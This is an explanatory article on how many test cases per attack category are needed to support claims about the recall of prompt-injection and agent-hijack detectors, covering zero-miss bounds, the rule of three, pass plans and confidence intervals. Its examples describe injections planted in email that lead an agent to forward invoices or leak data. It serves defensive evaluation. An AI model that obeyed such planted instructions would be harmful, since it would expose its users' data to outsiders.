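# How many rare test cases a detector evaluation needs to support claims about each category of attack or failure

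## What a perfect score on a few cases shows

A detector is any system that flags inputs, outputs or agent sessions as attacks or failures. It may be a set of hand-written rules, a trained classifier, or a language model set up as a judge. Before anyone relies on a detector, its builders usually test it on cases with known answers. Realistic attacks take work to collect, so the test often has only a handful of examples of each kind, and a decent detector will often catch all of them. Working out how much such a result supports mostly takes elementary probability. Medical researchers worked through the same problem decades ago for surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous outcome.

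### Fifty out of fifty

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team tests a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that an AI agent reads. For example, a message to an agent that handles someone's email might contain a line telling it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The team sorts injections into ten categories, such as attempts to leak data and orders disguised in an encoding. It writes five test injections for each category, and the detector flags all fifty.

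Each of the fifty is a positive case, meaning it contains a real attack or failure that the detector should flag. The test set also holds harmless cases, say 950 ordinary e-mails and web pages, that the detector should not flag. Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detection on web pages, defines its measures in the same way, with attacked pages as the positives.

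A category is a named type of attack or failure that someone wants to make a separate claim about, such as "this detector catches attempts to leak data". Separate claims are useful because recall can differ a lot between categories. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defence for agents that connect to their tools through a common standard. One configuration caught 92% of data-leak attacks but only 53% of the cases labelled "semantic attack".

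### Why the number of positives sets the limit

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is the most familiar score but the least useful one here. In a test set of 50 positives and 950 harmless cases, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. A detector that misses every case in one five-case category but classifies everything else correctly is 99.5% accurate. Both figures get closer to 100% as positives become rarer.

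Prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, is probably much lower in deployment than in most tests. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. Successful hijacks are likely to be a small share of an organisation's real sessions. This gap matters most for precision, the share of flagged cases that are real positives. One of their own detectors flagged 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of harmless ones. In 1,000 sessions of which 20 are attacks, it would flag about 15 attacks and 188 harmless sessions, for a precision of 7.6%.

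Recall does not change with prevalence in this way, as long as the kinds of attack stay the same, so it is the natural measure for a claim about one category. But it is calculated only from positive cases. If the team adds another 9,000 harmless e-mails to its test, it will know the false-alarm rate much better but learn nothing more about recall, and any claim about recall on data leaks will still rest on the five data-leak cases.

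A large test set can therefore contain almost no evidence on a particular category. The Model Context Protocol audit had 3,479 attack records, with 1,780 in its largest category and only one under "tool shadowing". The defence missed that record, so its recall for the category was 0%. If it had caught the record, its recall would have been 100%. General benchmarks have the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, which has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Scoring can also reduce the number of cases. *BrowseSafe++* excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from most of its measures, which is a reasonable convention but can reduce a category of five cases to four.

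### The chance of a perfect score

Suppose the detector's true recall on data-leak injections is 80%. Over the long run it would miss one in five, which most security teams would consider poor. The chance that it flags any one test case is 0.8, so the chance that it flags two in a row is 0.8 × 0.8, and the chance that it flags all five is 0.8 to the power 5, or 33%. In general, the chance of a perfect score on n cases is recall to the power n.

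| True recall | 3 cases | 5 cases | 10 cases | 20 cases | 59 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% | under 1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% | under 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A detector that catches 80% of attacks gets a perfect score on five cases about one time in three. One that catches 87% does so about half the time, and one that catches only 50% does so just 3% of the time. A perfect score on five cases is therefore some evidence that a detector isn't very bad, but it hardly distinguishes a mediocre detector from an excellent one.

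*PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark with between 145 and 200 attacks in each of six categories. One detector tested on it, a fine-tuned language model, flagged all 200 role-play attacks but averaged 95.8% recall on 200 "direct override" attacks, which is eight or nine misses. With only five attacks of each type, the detector would have caught all five direct-override attacks about four times in five, and both categories would then have had the same perfect score.

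Smaller miss rates take more test cases to detect. Graves (2025) calculates in *Rare events are hard to find* that a drug side effect affecting 1% of patients has a 36.6% chance of not appearing in a trial of 100 patients. A detector with a 1% miss rate has the same chance of catching all 100 attacks in a test.

### The zero-miss bound

In practice nobody knows the true recall, so a team with a perfect score needs to know which miss rates are still plausible. It can check by calculating how often a given miss rate would produce a perfect score. With five cases, a miss rate of 20% would do so 33% of the time, so the result is little evidence against it. A miss rate of 40% would do so 8% of the time, and a miss rate of 50% only 3% of the time. Some miss rate between 40% and 50% would produce a perfect score exactly 5% of the time, and 5% is the conventional cutoff below which statisticians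 stop treating a miss rate as compatible with the data.

To find that rate, call the miss rate m and set the chance of a perfect score equal to 0.05:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This m is the zero-miss bound, the highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no misses in n independent cases. The confidence is one-sided because, with no misses, only the upper limit is in question. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials, with a general error rate α in place of 0.05. A team content with 90% confidence can therefore use 0.10, which lowers the bound for five cases from 45% to 37%.

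| Positive cases, all flagged | Zero-miss bound (95%) | Lowest compatible recall | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% | just over 95% | 5.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% | just over 99% | 1.0% |

So five out of five supports the claim "recall in this category is above 55%", and a stronger claim at the same confidence needs either more cases or some other source of evidence. Pooled, the fifty flags bound the average miss rate over the ten categories at just under 6%, though one category could be much worse than the average. The table includes 59 and 299 because they are the smallest numbers of cases that bring the bound below 5% and below 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same 299 for tests that look for harmful outputs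 occurring at a rate of 1%. Someone who fixes the claim in advance can use the table to find the per-category minimum, which is the smallest number of positive cases a category needs to support that claim.

The bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many cases. That is faster than usual in statistics. Cook notes in *First time seeing a rare event* that with a moderate mix of successes and failures, the width of an interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. But with five cases, just one miss raises the 95% bound on the miss rate from 45% to 66%.

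The error bar that most evaluations report would not show this uncertainty. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion is the square root of recall × (1 − recall) / n, which is zero when the observed recall is 100%. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, the interval then collapses to a point and wrongly suggests certainty, when a small sample should cause the most doubt. They recommend other intervals, and consider those from the exact method, of which the zero-miss bound is a special case, somewhat too wide in practice. Their Bayesian alternative lowers the upper bound on the miss rate for five cases to 39%, which is too small a difference to change what five cases can establish.

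Some recent work does report zero counts as bounds. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for AI evaluation, reports that its method raised a signal for 0 of 20 components where there was nothing to find. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, compares that limit with a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand, and explicitly declines to claim that the method has no false positives. Abbasi and colleagues likewise report a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4% for a detector that flagged none of 825 harmless sessions.

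### The rule of three

The last column of the table approximates m as 3/n, which people can work out in their heads. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − m) = −2.996. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m, so m is about 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" widely known in 1983 with a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the rule's origin as unknown and traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations,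 none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to the loss of a limb or to death. The highest rate of such injuries compatible with the data ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

The shortcut is accurate only when m is small, which it isn't with few cases. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 cases, and note that at 20 it is still close, giving 15% against an exact 14%. At five cases it gives 60% against an exact 45%, at three it gives 100% against 63%, and at two it gives an impossible 150%. The shortcut always errs towards caution, because 3/n is always larger than the exact bound, but with five cases per category the error is large enough that a team should use the full formula.

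Software can introduce a smaller discrepancy. Many programs compute a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% error at each end. With no misses, the lower limit is zero and error is possible only at the upper end, so the reported "95%" interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For five out of five, the exact two-sided interval puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 52% instead of 45%. Both limits are correct, but the first has 97.5% confidence and the second has 95%.

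### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the method of calculation. If many teams tested many detectors and each computed an exact one-sided limit this way, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true miss rate of the detector tested. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, recall that Jerzy Neyman, who proposed confidence intervals, repeatedly stressed that this property belongs to a long series of intervals and not to any single one.

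Readers can easily mistake this result for a 95% probability that this particular detector misses fewer than 45% of attacks. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistake the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, and traces it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found such misreadings in every population that researchers had examined, including people with long experience.

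Assigning probabilities to the miss rate itself requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each miss rate was before the test. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, then after the detector catches five out of five cases, there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 39%, and its average value is one in seven, or 14%. The choice of prior matters more than usual when there are no misses. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that after ten trials with no misses, the 95% upper limit ranges from nearly zero to 24% across several priors that statisticians regard as neutral.

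Real prior knowledge can matter even more. Winkler and colleagues revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But the old agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that record lowers the 95% point to 0.11%. A team facing a new category of attack will often have no comparable record, and its prior is then largely a guess.

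The bound is also not an estimate of the miss rate. Eypasch and colleagues note that a small surgical series has a higher upper limit than a large one, but this does not mean its patients ran a higher risk. Treating the bound as the expected value can even make a risk look too small. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. When they used the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate, the baby's chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3%. Multiplying expected attacks by the 45% bound to forecast how many will get past the detector is a similar mistake.

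### What the bound assumes

The formula multiplies the same recall by itself n times, which is valid only if the cases are independent, meaning that the detector is no more likely to catch one case because it caught another. The detector may catch five rewordings of a single injection because they all contain the same giveaway phrase. The n to use in the formula is then closer to one than to five, and for n = 1 the bound is 95%.

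The cases must also come from the population the claim is about. Ideally, the five data-leak injections would be a random draw from all the data-leak injections the detector will ever encounter. Nobody has a list of those to draw from, and test authors mostly write cases themselves or take them from public collections. Greenland and colleagues remark that random-sampling assumptions are easy to write down but hard to satisfy or check in practice. Kaur rightly lists representative inputs as a requirement separate from sample size, because more cases from the wrong source make the bound smaller without making it more relevant.

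*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar items. If the detector always gives the same answer to the same input, its recall on the five test cases is 100%, with no uncertainty. The 45% figure applies only to the wider population, and only to the extent that the five cases represent it.

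Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. On that benchmark's own test split, it flagged 76% of 831 attacked sessions and none of the 825 harmless ones. A classifier of the same type, with its threshold still set using AgentDrift data, flagged none of the 2,294 hijacked sessions in AgentDojo, a benchmark with different agents and tools. The 831 attacked sessions are enough to estimate recall with a sampling error of about three percentage points, but only for sessions produced the way AgentDrift produces them.

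## The case for a few examples per category

A team can accept this arithmetic and still write only five cases per category. It may only want to find and fix the detector's large gaps rather than estimate recall, and a small test reveals such gaps fairly well.

### Looking for failures

A single miss refutes the claim that a detector catches every data-leak injection, however few cases were tested, as long as the missed case really is a data-leak injection. The number of cases affects how likely the test is to reveal a miss if the detector has a problem. That probability is one minus the chance of a perfect score. Five cases will expose at least one miss 97% of the time if the detector misses half of the attacks in a category, but only 41% of the time if it misses 10%.

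These figures assume that the cases are drawn at random, but someone looking for failures has no reason to draw them that way. Suppose a detector misses 10% of data-leak injections overall but 30% of those buried in long documents. Five injections of the buried kind will expose at least one miss 83% of the time. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 13 AI agents on two sets of programming tasks. On both sets, every agent failed more often on the 20% of tasks that a language model judged hardest than on a random 20%. Choosing tasks by difficulty did not work for estimating the agents' success rates on the full sets, since hard tasks make any agent look worse than it is.

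A miss also shows the team where to look next. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing agent failures, follows up a failure with "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, the data or the output format. A team whose detector missed an injection in a calendar invitation could do the same by hand, by writing a few more invitations with different instructions. If the detector misses those too, the team has found a weakness it can fix without knowing the exact miss rate.

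Some failures also matter more than their frequency suggests. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a frequent tool error that the agent recovers from may deserve less attention than a rare error that invalidates a whole evaluation. The guide also states that a small review of failures cannot estimate a low failure rate with any precision, and that doing so requires a separate sampling design.

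### Breadth against depth

Suppose the team can write 100 attacks and has fifty categories to cover. If it writes two attacks for each category, it will find any category that the detector misses entirely. If it writes fifty attacks for each of two categories, it will learn how well the detector handles those two but leave the other forty-eight untested. If the detector entirely misses three of the fifty categories, two categories picked at random would include at least one of those three only 12% of the time.

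Complete blind spots do occur. Any single hijacked session from AgentDojo would have revealed the one in Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier.

Spreading the cases across more categories also finds more of the partial failures. The table shows four ways to divide 100 attacks among 50 categories.

| Cases per category | Categories tested | Chance of exposing a 50% miss rate in a tested category | Chance of exposing a 10% miss rate in a tested category |
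|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 75% | 19% |
| 5 | 20 | 97% | 41% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 50 | 2 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

If all fifty categories had a miss rate of 10%, the team would expect to see misses in nine or ten of them by testing two cases in each. Testing fifty cases in each of two categories would reveal misses in two categories at most. Once a category has produced a miss, the team knows the detector can fail there, so additional cases are more useful in other categories. But if a particular category has a 10% miss rate, two cases will reveal no misses 81% of the time.

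The number of categories can also make deep testing impractical. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes prompt injections along nine dimensions and recommends that benchmark developers report how well they cover each dimension and which categories occur together. If each dimension had only two values, there would be 512 combinations, and testing each with 59 cases would take more than 30,000 attacks. Developers following the paper's checklist would instead add new cases for underrepresented categories and combinations, and list what they left out on purpose.

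Variety is useful within a category too. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which presents a filter that keeps an agent within its assigned role, made variety a central goal for its dataset of 2,076 messages so that a filter could not score well just by fitting one narrow template. By the same reasoning, five data-leak injections that work in different ways are more likely to expose a weakness than five versions of the same idea.

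### Rules that behave the same way every time

Some detectors are short pieces of code. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, a guide from January 2026, includes one that checks whether a coding agent installed the software packages its project needs. The code searches the agent's log for a command containing "npm install" and accepts it whether the command has finished or only started.

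Running this check on 100 logs that all contain the ordinary command would teach the team nothing that the first log didn't. Four well-chosen logs would teach it much more:

- a log with the ordinary command, which the check should accept
- a log with no install command, which it should flag
- a log where the agent used the shorthand "npm i", which the check will wrongly flag
- a log where the installation started and then crashed, which the check will wrongly accept if the aim is to have the packages in place

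A rule like this is deterministic, meaning it gives the same answer whenever the same conditions hold. A programmer can read the conditions in the code and write a test for each one, and each test then represents every input that meets those conditions. The number of test cases the team needs therefore depends on the number of conditions.

This reasoning does not carry over to a trained classifier. It may also always give the same answer to the same input, but nobody can list its conditions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests unit tests for both rule-based filters and classifiers, using a suite of prompts that ask for forbidden things such as a diagnosis. Such a suite can cover every condition in a filter's code, but it covers only a sample of the inputs that matter for a classifier. The paper also recommends adding new prompts from time to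 time, because a fixed suite becomes outdated.

Even a correctly coded rule can have poor recall. A rule that decodes Base64, a common text encoding, before searching for passwords may pass every test its author can think of and still miss every leak that uses another encoding. Estimating the share of real leaks that meet the rule's conditions requires a sample of real leaks.

### What Husain and Shankar recommend

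The most specific recent advice on numbers comes from *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (1 September 2026) by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on testing AI products. They count examples for product tests in general, but the checks they describe are detectors in the sense used here. Their "Fail" examples are positive cases and their "Pass" examples are harmless ones.

They recommend first collecting about 100 varied traces (complete records of user sessions) and reading at least 30 of them without AI help, writing down anything that seems wrong. An AI agent can then search the rest for similar problems, with a person accepting or rejecting each suggestion. The team should review at least 100 traces and stop only when further traces reveal no new kinds of failure and don't change the existing categories. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation.

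For a check written in code, they ask for examples that should pass and examples that should fail for every condition, plus important edge cases. A check with one rule may need only a few of each. For a language model that acts as a judge, they ask for 100 to 200 examples per failure mode, labelled by a trusted expert in the subject. They divide these examples as follows:

| Set | Share of examples | Use |
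|---|---|---|
| Train | 10–20% | Examples that may appear in the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | Checking and improving the judge |
| Test | 40–45% | One final check |

Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples. The team also keeps a set of examples that covers important workflows and confirmed failures, and runs it after each change to the product. This set often grows to 100 or more examples.

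So Husain and Shankar support small counts only for checks written in code. They recommend many more examples for judges, but the low end of their range, 100 labelled examples, is slightly too small for their own split. It leaves at most 45 examples in the test set, which is too few for 30 passing and 30 failing ones. With 200 labelled examples, the test set has up to 90, of which 45 are failing if the halves are equal. If a judge flagged all 45, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 6.4%.

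A team that stops reading traces because the last 30, drawn at random, revealed nothing new could still have missed kinds of failure that together affect roughly 10% of sessions. Husain and Shankar note in their longer collection of answers, *AI Evals* (2026), that a small random batch can miss rare cases, and they recommend targeted searches for those.

### Why developers start small

Anthropic gives similar advice about testing agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes starting with about 20 queries that reflected real use. Early in development, a prompt change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and a few test cases are enough to detect that. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, for the same reason. It adds that tests get harder to build the longer a team waits, because the team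 then has to work out what success means from a system that is already running.

OpenAI's guide recommends starting with 10 to 20 prompts for a single skill, a packaged set of instructions for an agent. Each prompt tests something slightly different, and at least one should be a request that should not trigger the skill. The team then adds a prompt whenever it finds a real failure.

A few examples are enough to detect a large improvement. With 20 independent tasks per version, an improvement from 30% to 80% raises the expected score from 6 to 16, and the better version will almost always score higher. An improvement from 90% to 95% raises the expected score only from 18 to 19, and the better version will score no higher than the worse one about 39% of the time. Anthropic accordingly says that more mature agents may need larger and harder tests. The same applies to a detector that already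 catches most attacks, so using a few examples per category suits the first weeks of building a detector much better than the decision to rely on it.

The other main reason is the money and expert time that more examples require. In its January post, Anthropic describes human grading as expensive, slow and often dependent on access to experts. It also asks that two experts independently reach the same verdict on every task. If an expert needs half an hour to write and check one realistic attack, five attacks in each of ten categories take 25 hours. Fifty-nine in each, the number that brings the zero-miss bound below 5%, take 295 hours, or more than seven working weeks. At the scale Husain and Shankar recommend, judges for ten failure modes would need 1,000 to 2,000 labels. In *AI Evals*, they advise teams to reserve such judges for failures that persist after simpler fixes.

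Checking existing cases can also be a better use of time than adding new ones. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found faults, including overly strict grading and ambiguous tasks. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, it scored 95%. Adding more tasks with the same faults would have made the original score more precise without correcting it.

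Trivedy, Daugherty and colleagues (2026) at LangChain, which makes software for building agents, object to large test sets for a different reason. In *How we build evals for Deep Agents*, they argue that developers adjust an agent until it passes each test, so every test they keep influences how the agent behaves. Hundreds of carelessly chosen tests can raise the score without making the agent better at what its users need. This is a good argument for choosing tests carefully, but it doesn't show that a small number of tests can measure a rate.

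Some developer advice favours large test sets. An older page of Anthropic's documentation recommends putting volume before quality, by using many automatically graded questions rather than fewer graded by hand. One of its examples uses 1,000 labelled tweets. This advice is compatible with the case for small sets if test cases are easy to produce in one setting and hard to produce in the other. Realistic attacks on an agent are usually hard to produce.

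### Claims that a small test supports

The detector in the earlier example flagged all fifty injections, so the team can fairly write that it tried five injections in each of ten categories and found no gross failure. That is useful to know before a first internal trial. The result is more reassuring if the injections were varied and difficult, although nobody can say exactly how much more.

The team cannot claim that the detector works in each category. A detector with a true recall of 99% in nine categories and 80% in the tenth would still flag all fifty injections about one time in five. The claim also doesn't define "works", and a detector that misses a fifth of data-leak attempts may be acceptable as one of several defences but not as the only one.

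Adding cases to a search for weaknesses does not necessarily turn it into a measurement. *HateCheck* (2020) is a suite that tests hate speech detectors on 29 abilities, such as recognising hate phrased as a question. Many of these abilities have far more than five cases. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 140 for strong expressions of hatred, made by inserting the names of different groups into simple sentences. Even so, *HateCheck* warns that a good result on one of its tests shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness, and it recommends using the suite alongside a separate test set of real hate speech.

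## The case for a statistical minimum in every category

People who want a minimum in every category base it on the claim a team intends to make. If a team wants to say that its detector misses fewer than 5% of data-leak injections, that claim determines how many data-leak injections the test must contain. A team that can't include that many has to make a weaker claim.

### From a tolerated miss rate to a number of cases

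The calculation is the zero-miss bound in reverse. The team chooses the highest miss rate it can tolerate, m, and a confidence level, usually 95%. It then finds the smallest number of cases on which a detector with exactly that miss rate would get a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

With m at 5%, the division gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

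The tolerated miss rate should depend on how much damage a miss does. An agent that handles email might face injections that make it add an advertisement to its replies, which is embarrassing but easy to put right. Other injections might make it leak customer records or send money to a stranger. The team could reasonably set a different limit for each:

| Category | Tolerated miss rate | Cases at 90% confidence | Cases at 95% | Cases at 99% |
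|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted advertising | 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| Leaked records | 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| Unauthorised payments | 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

All of these numbers apply only if the detector misses none of the test cases. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about one and a half times as many cases, whereas lowering the limit from 5% to 1% takes five times as many.

One way to choose m is to decide how many successful attacks the team could tolerate. If it expects 200 payment injections a year and could tolerate two successes, it needs a miss rate of 1%. If a person approves every payment and would stop nine out of ten of the attacks that the detector misses, a miss rate of 10% leads to the same two successes, and the minimum falls from 299 cases to 29. The team then needs separate evidence that the person would stop nine out of ten.

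The team should also write the limit down before it runs the test. Otherwise it can see a perfect score on 14 cases and then set the limit at 20% to fit the result.

### Good detectors that fail

A rule that allows no misses in 59 cases rarely passes a detector with 95% recall, but it also fails many detectors that are much better. A detector with 99% recall has a miss rate only a fifth of the limit, yet it catches all 59 cases just 55% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a detector would need 99.8% recall.

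Every zero-miss rule at 95% confidence has the same problem, whatever the tolerated miss rate. For a detector to have a 90% chance of passing, its true miss rate has to be about 28 times lower than the tolerated one.

This problem gets much worse when the rule applies to many categories. If a test has ten categories of 59 cases each, a detector with 99% recall in every category would pass all ten only 0.3% of the time. A team that required a pass in every category would almost certainly reject it, or would be tempted to find reasons not to count the misses.

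### Plans that allow misses

The remedy is to test more cases and allow a few misses. For a plan that allows one miss, the team adds the chance of no misses to the chance of exactly one, and looks for the smallest n that keeps the sum at or below 5% when the true miss rate is 5%:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This requires 93 cases. The number of cases for plans that allow more misses is calculated the same way. Every row of this table supports the same claim, a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, but a good detector is more likely to pass under some plans than others.

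| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing with 97% recall | With 98% recall | With 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 32% | 63% | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 37% | 70% | 96% |

Using 181 cases instead of 59 raises the chance of passing from 55% to 96% for a detector with 99% recall. For one with 97% recall, the chance rises only from 17% to 37%, because a true miss rate of 3% is hard to distinguish from one of 5% without several hundred cases. The best plan therefore depends on the recall the team expects. If recall is probably above 99.5%, the 59-case plan is reasonable. If it is probably around 98%, the team should plan for well over 181 cases or accept a higher limit on the miss rate.

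The number of allowed misses has to be set before testing starts. Suppose a team tests 59 cases, sees one miss, adds 34 more cases with no further misses, and reports one miss in 93. This result matches the second row of the table, but the team had two chances to pass, so a detector with 95% recall would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If the team would also have continued to 124 cases after a second miss, the figure rises to 9.3%.

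### Stopping early

A team can check its results as they come in if its stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, develop such a rule for showing that an AI model can succeed at a harmful act no more often than a stated threshold. The problem has the same form as testing a detector, with a successful harmful act in place of a miss. They use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test and report that, when the capability is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

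The test compares two miss rates, for example 1% and 5%. After each case, the team updates a ratio that measures how much better the results fit the 1% rate than the 5% rate. A catch multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A miss multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the team accepts a 5% chance of passing a detector that misses 5% of cases and a 10% chance of failing one that misses 1%, the detector passes when the ratio reaches 18 and fails when it drops to about 0.11.

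A detector with no misses passes after 71 cases. One miss raises this to 111, and the detector fails if its second miss comes within the first 25 cases. A detector with 99% recall needs roughly 100 cases on average, while the smallest fixed plan that passes it at least 90% of the time needs 153. An individual test can still take more than 153 cases, since a detector with three widely spaced misses passes only after 191.

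A sequential test saves little if the team has already prepared all 153 cases, since preparing them is most of the expense. To save more, the team has to prepare the cases in batches. Each batch needs the same mix of easy and difficult attacks, or the test may stop before it reaches the difficult ones.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations. They conclude that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were based on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

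### Measuring recall instead of testing a limit

Some teams don't have a limit to test. They want to know what the recall is, within a few percentage points, so that they can plan around it. The usual formula for that purpose starts from an expected recall r and a margin h on either side:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / h²

If the team expects 90% recall and wants to know it to within five points, it needs 139 cases. If it has no idea what to expect, it should plan for 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, which takes 385 cases for the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

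Neither calculation can replace the other. A team whose detector catches 125 of 139 attacks has a good estimate of its recall, about 90%, but can't claim a miss rate below 5% or even below 10%. Catching 59 of 59 lets a team claim a miss rate below 5% with far fewer cases, but doesn't show whether the true rate is 4% or 0.1%. The formula for estimating recall also fails for very good detectors, because it gives a required sample size of zero when the expected recall is 100%.

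Comparing two detectors is a separate and often harder problem. Kaur calculates that 520 trials with no failures change the odds between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

### Which interval to use

Once the results are in, the team has to choose a method for the interval it reports. Bowyer and colleagues compared five methods on simulated tests, where they knew the true success rate and could check how often each interval contained it. The five methods work as follows:

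- The normal approximation takes the observed recall and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors.
- The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the recalls in those samples.
- The Wilson interval includes every true recall that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true recall instead of the observed one.
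- The Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact method, excludes a true recall only if it would produce a result at least as extreme, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time.
- The Bayesian interval treats all recalls as equally plausible beforehand, updates on the results, and takes the middle 95% of what remains.

The basic experiment used 100 true success rates drawn evenly from between 0 and 100%. For each rate, there were 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total, and the whole experiment was repeated with five random seeds. Intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true rate much less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence at every size, and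 the Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than necessary.

These averages weight all success rates equally, but the normal approximation does worse near 100%, where a good detector's recall should be. For a detector with 95% recall and 30 test cases, the approximation's nominal 95% interval contains the true recall only 78% of the time. Most of the failures come from perfect scores, which occur in 21% of such tests and give an interval with no width. The table shows the intervals that the five methods give for a perfect score on ten cases and for a single miss.

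| Method | Recall interval, 10 of 10 caught | Recall interval, 9 of 10 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 71% to 109% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 70% to 100% |
| Wilson | 72% to 100% | 60% to 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 69% to 100% | 55% to 99.7% |
| Bayesian, even prior | 72% to 99.8% | 59% to 98% |

When a detector catches all ten test cases, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width because every resample contains only catches, no matter how many are drawn. Bowyer and colleagues applied the normal approximation to real results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition, and found that some intervals had zero width and others ran past 100%.

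They also checked whether the Bayesian method depends on its uniform prior. When they instead drew the true rates from a narrow range around 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, though this mostly went away as the tests grew. Intervals that are too wide make a detector's performance look less certain than it is, which is the safer mistake for a security team.

Their preference for Wilson or Bayesian intervals is sensible for reporting an estimate, but the exact method has an advantage for a pass rule that can't be seen in their averages. With a one-sided Wilson limit, a team could claim 95% recall after 52 catches in a row, and a detector with exactly 95% recall has a 6.9% chance of achieving that. The exact method requires 59 in a row, which reduces the chance to 4.8%. A team that has promised an error rate of at most 5% in each category should therefore use the exact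 method.

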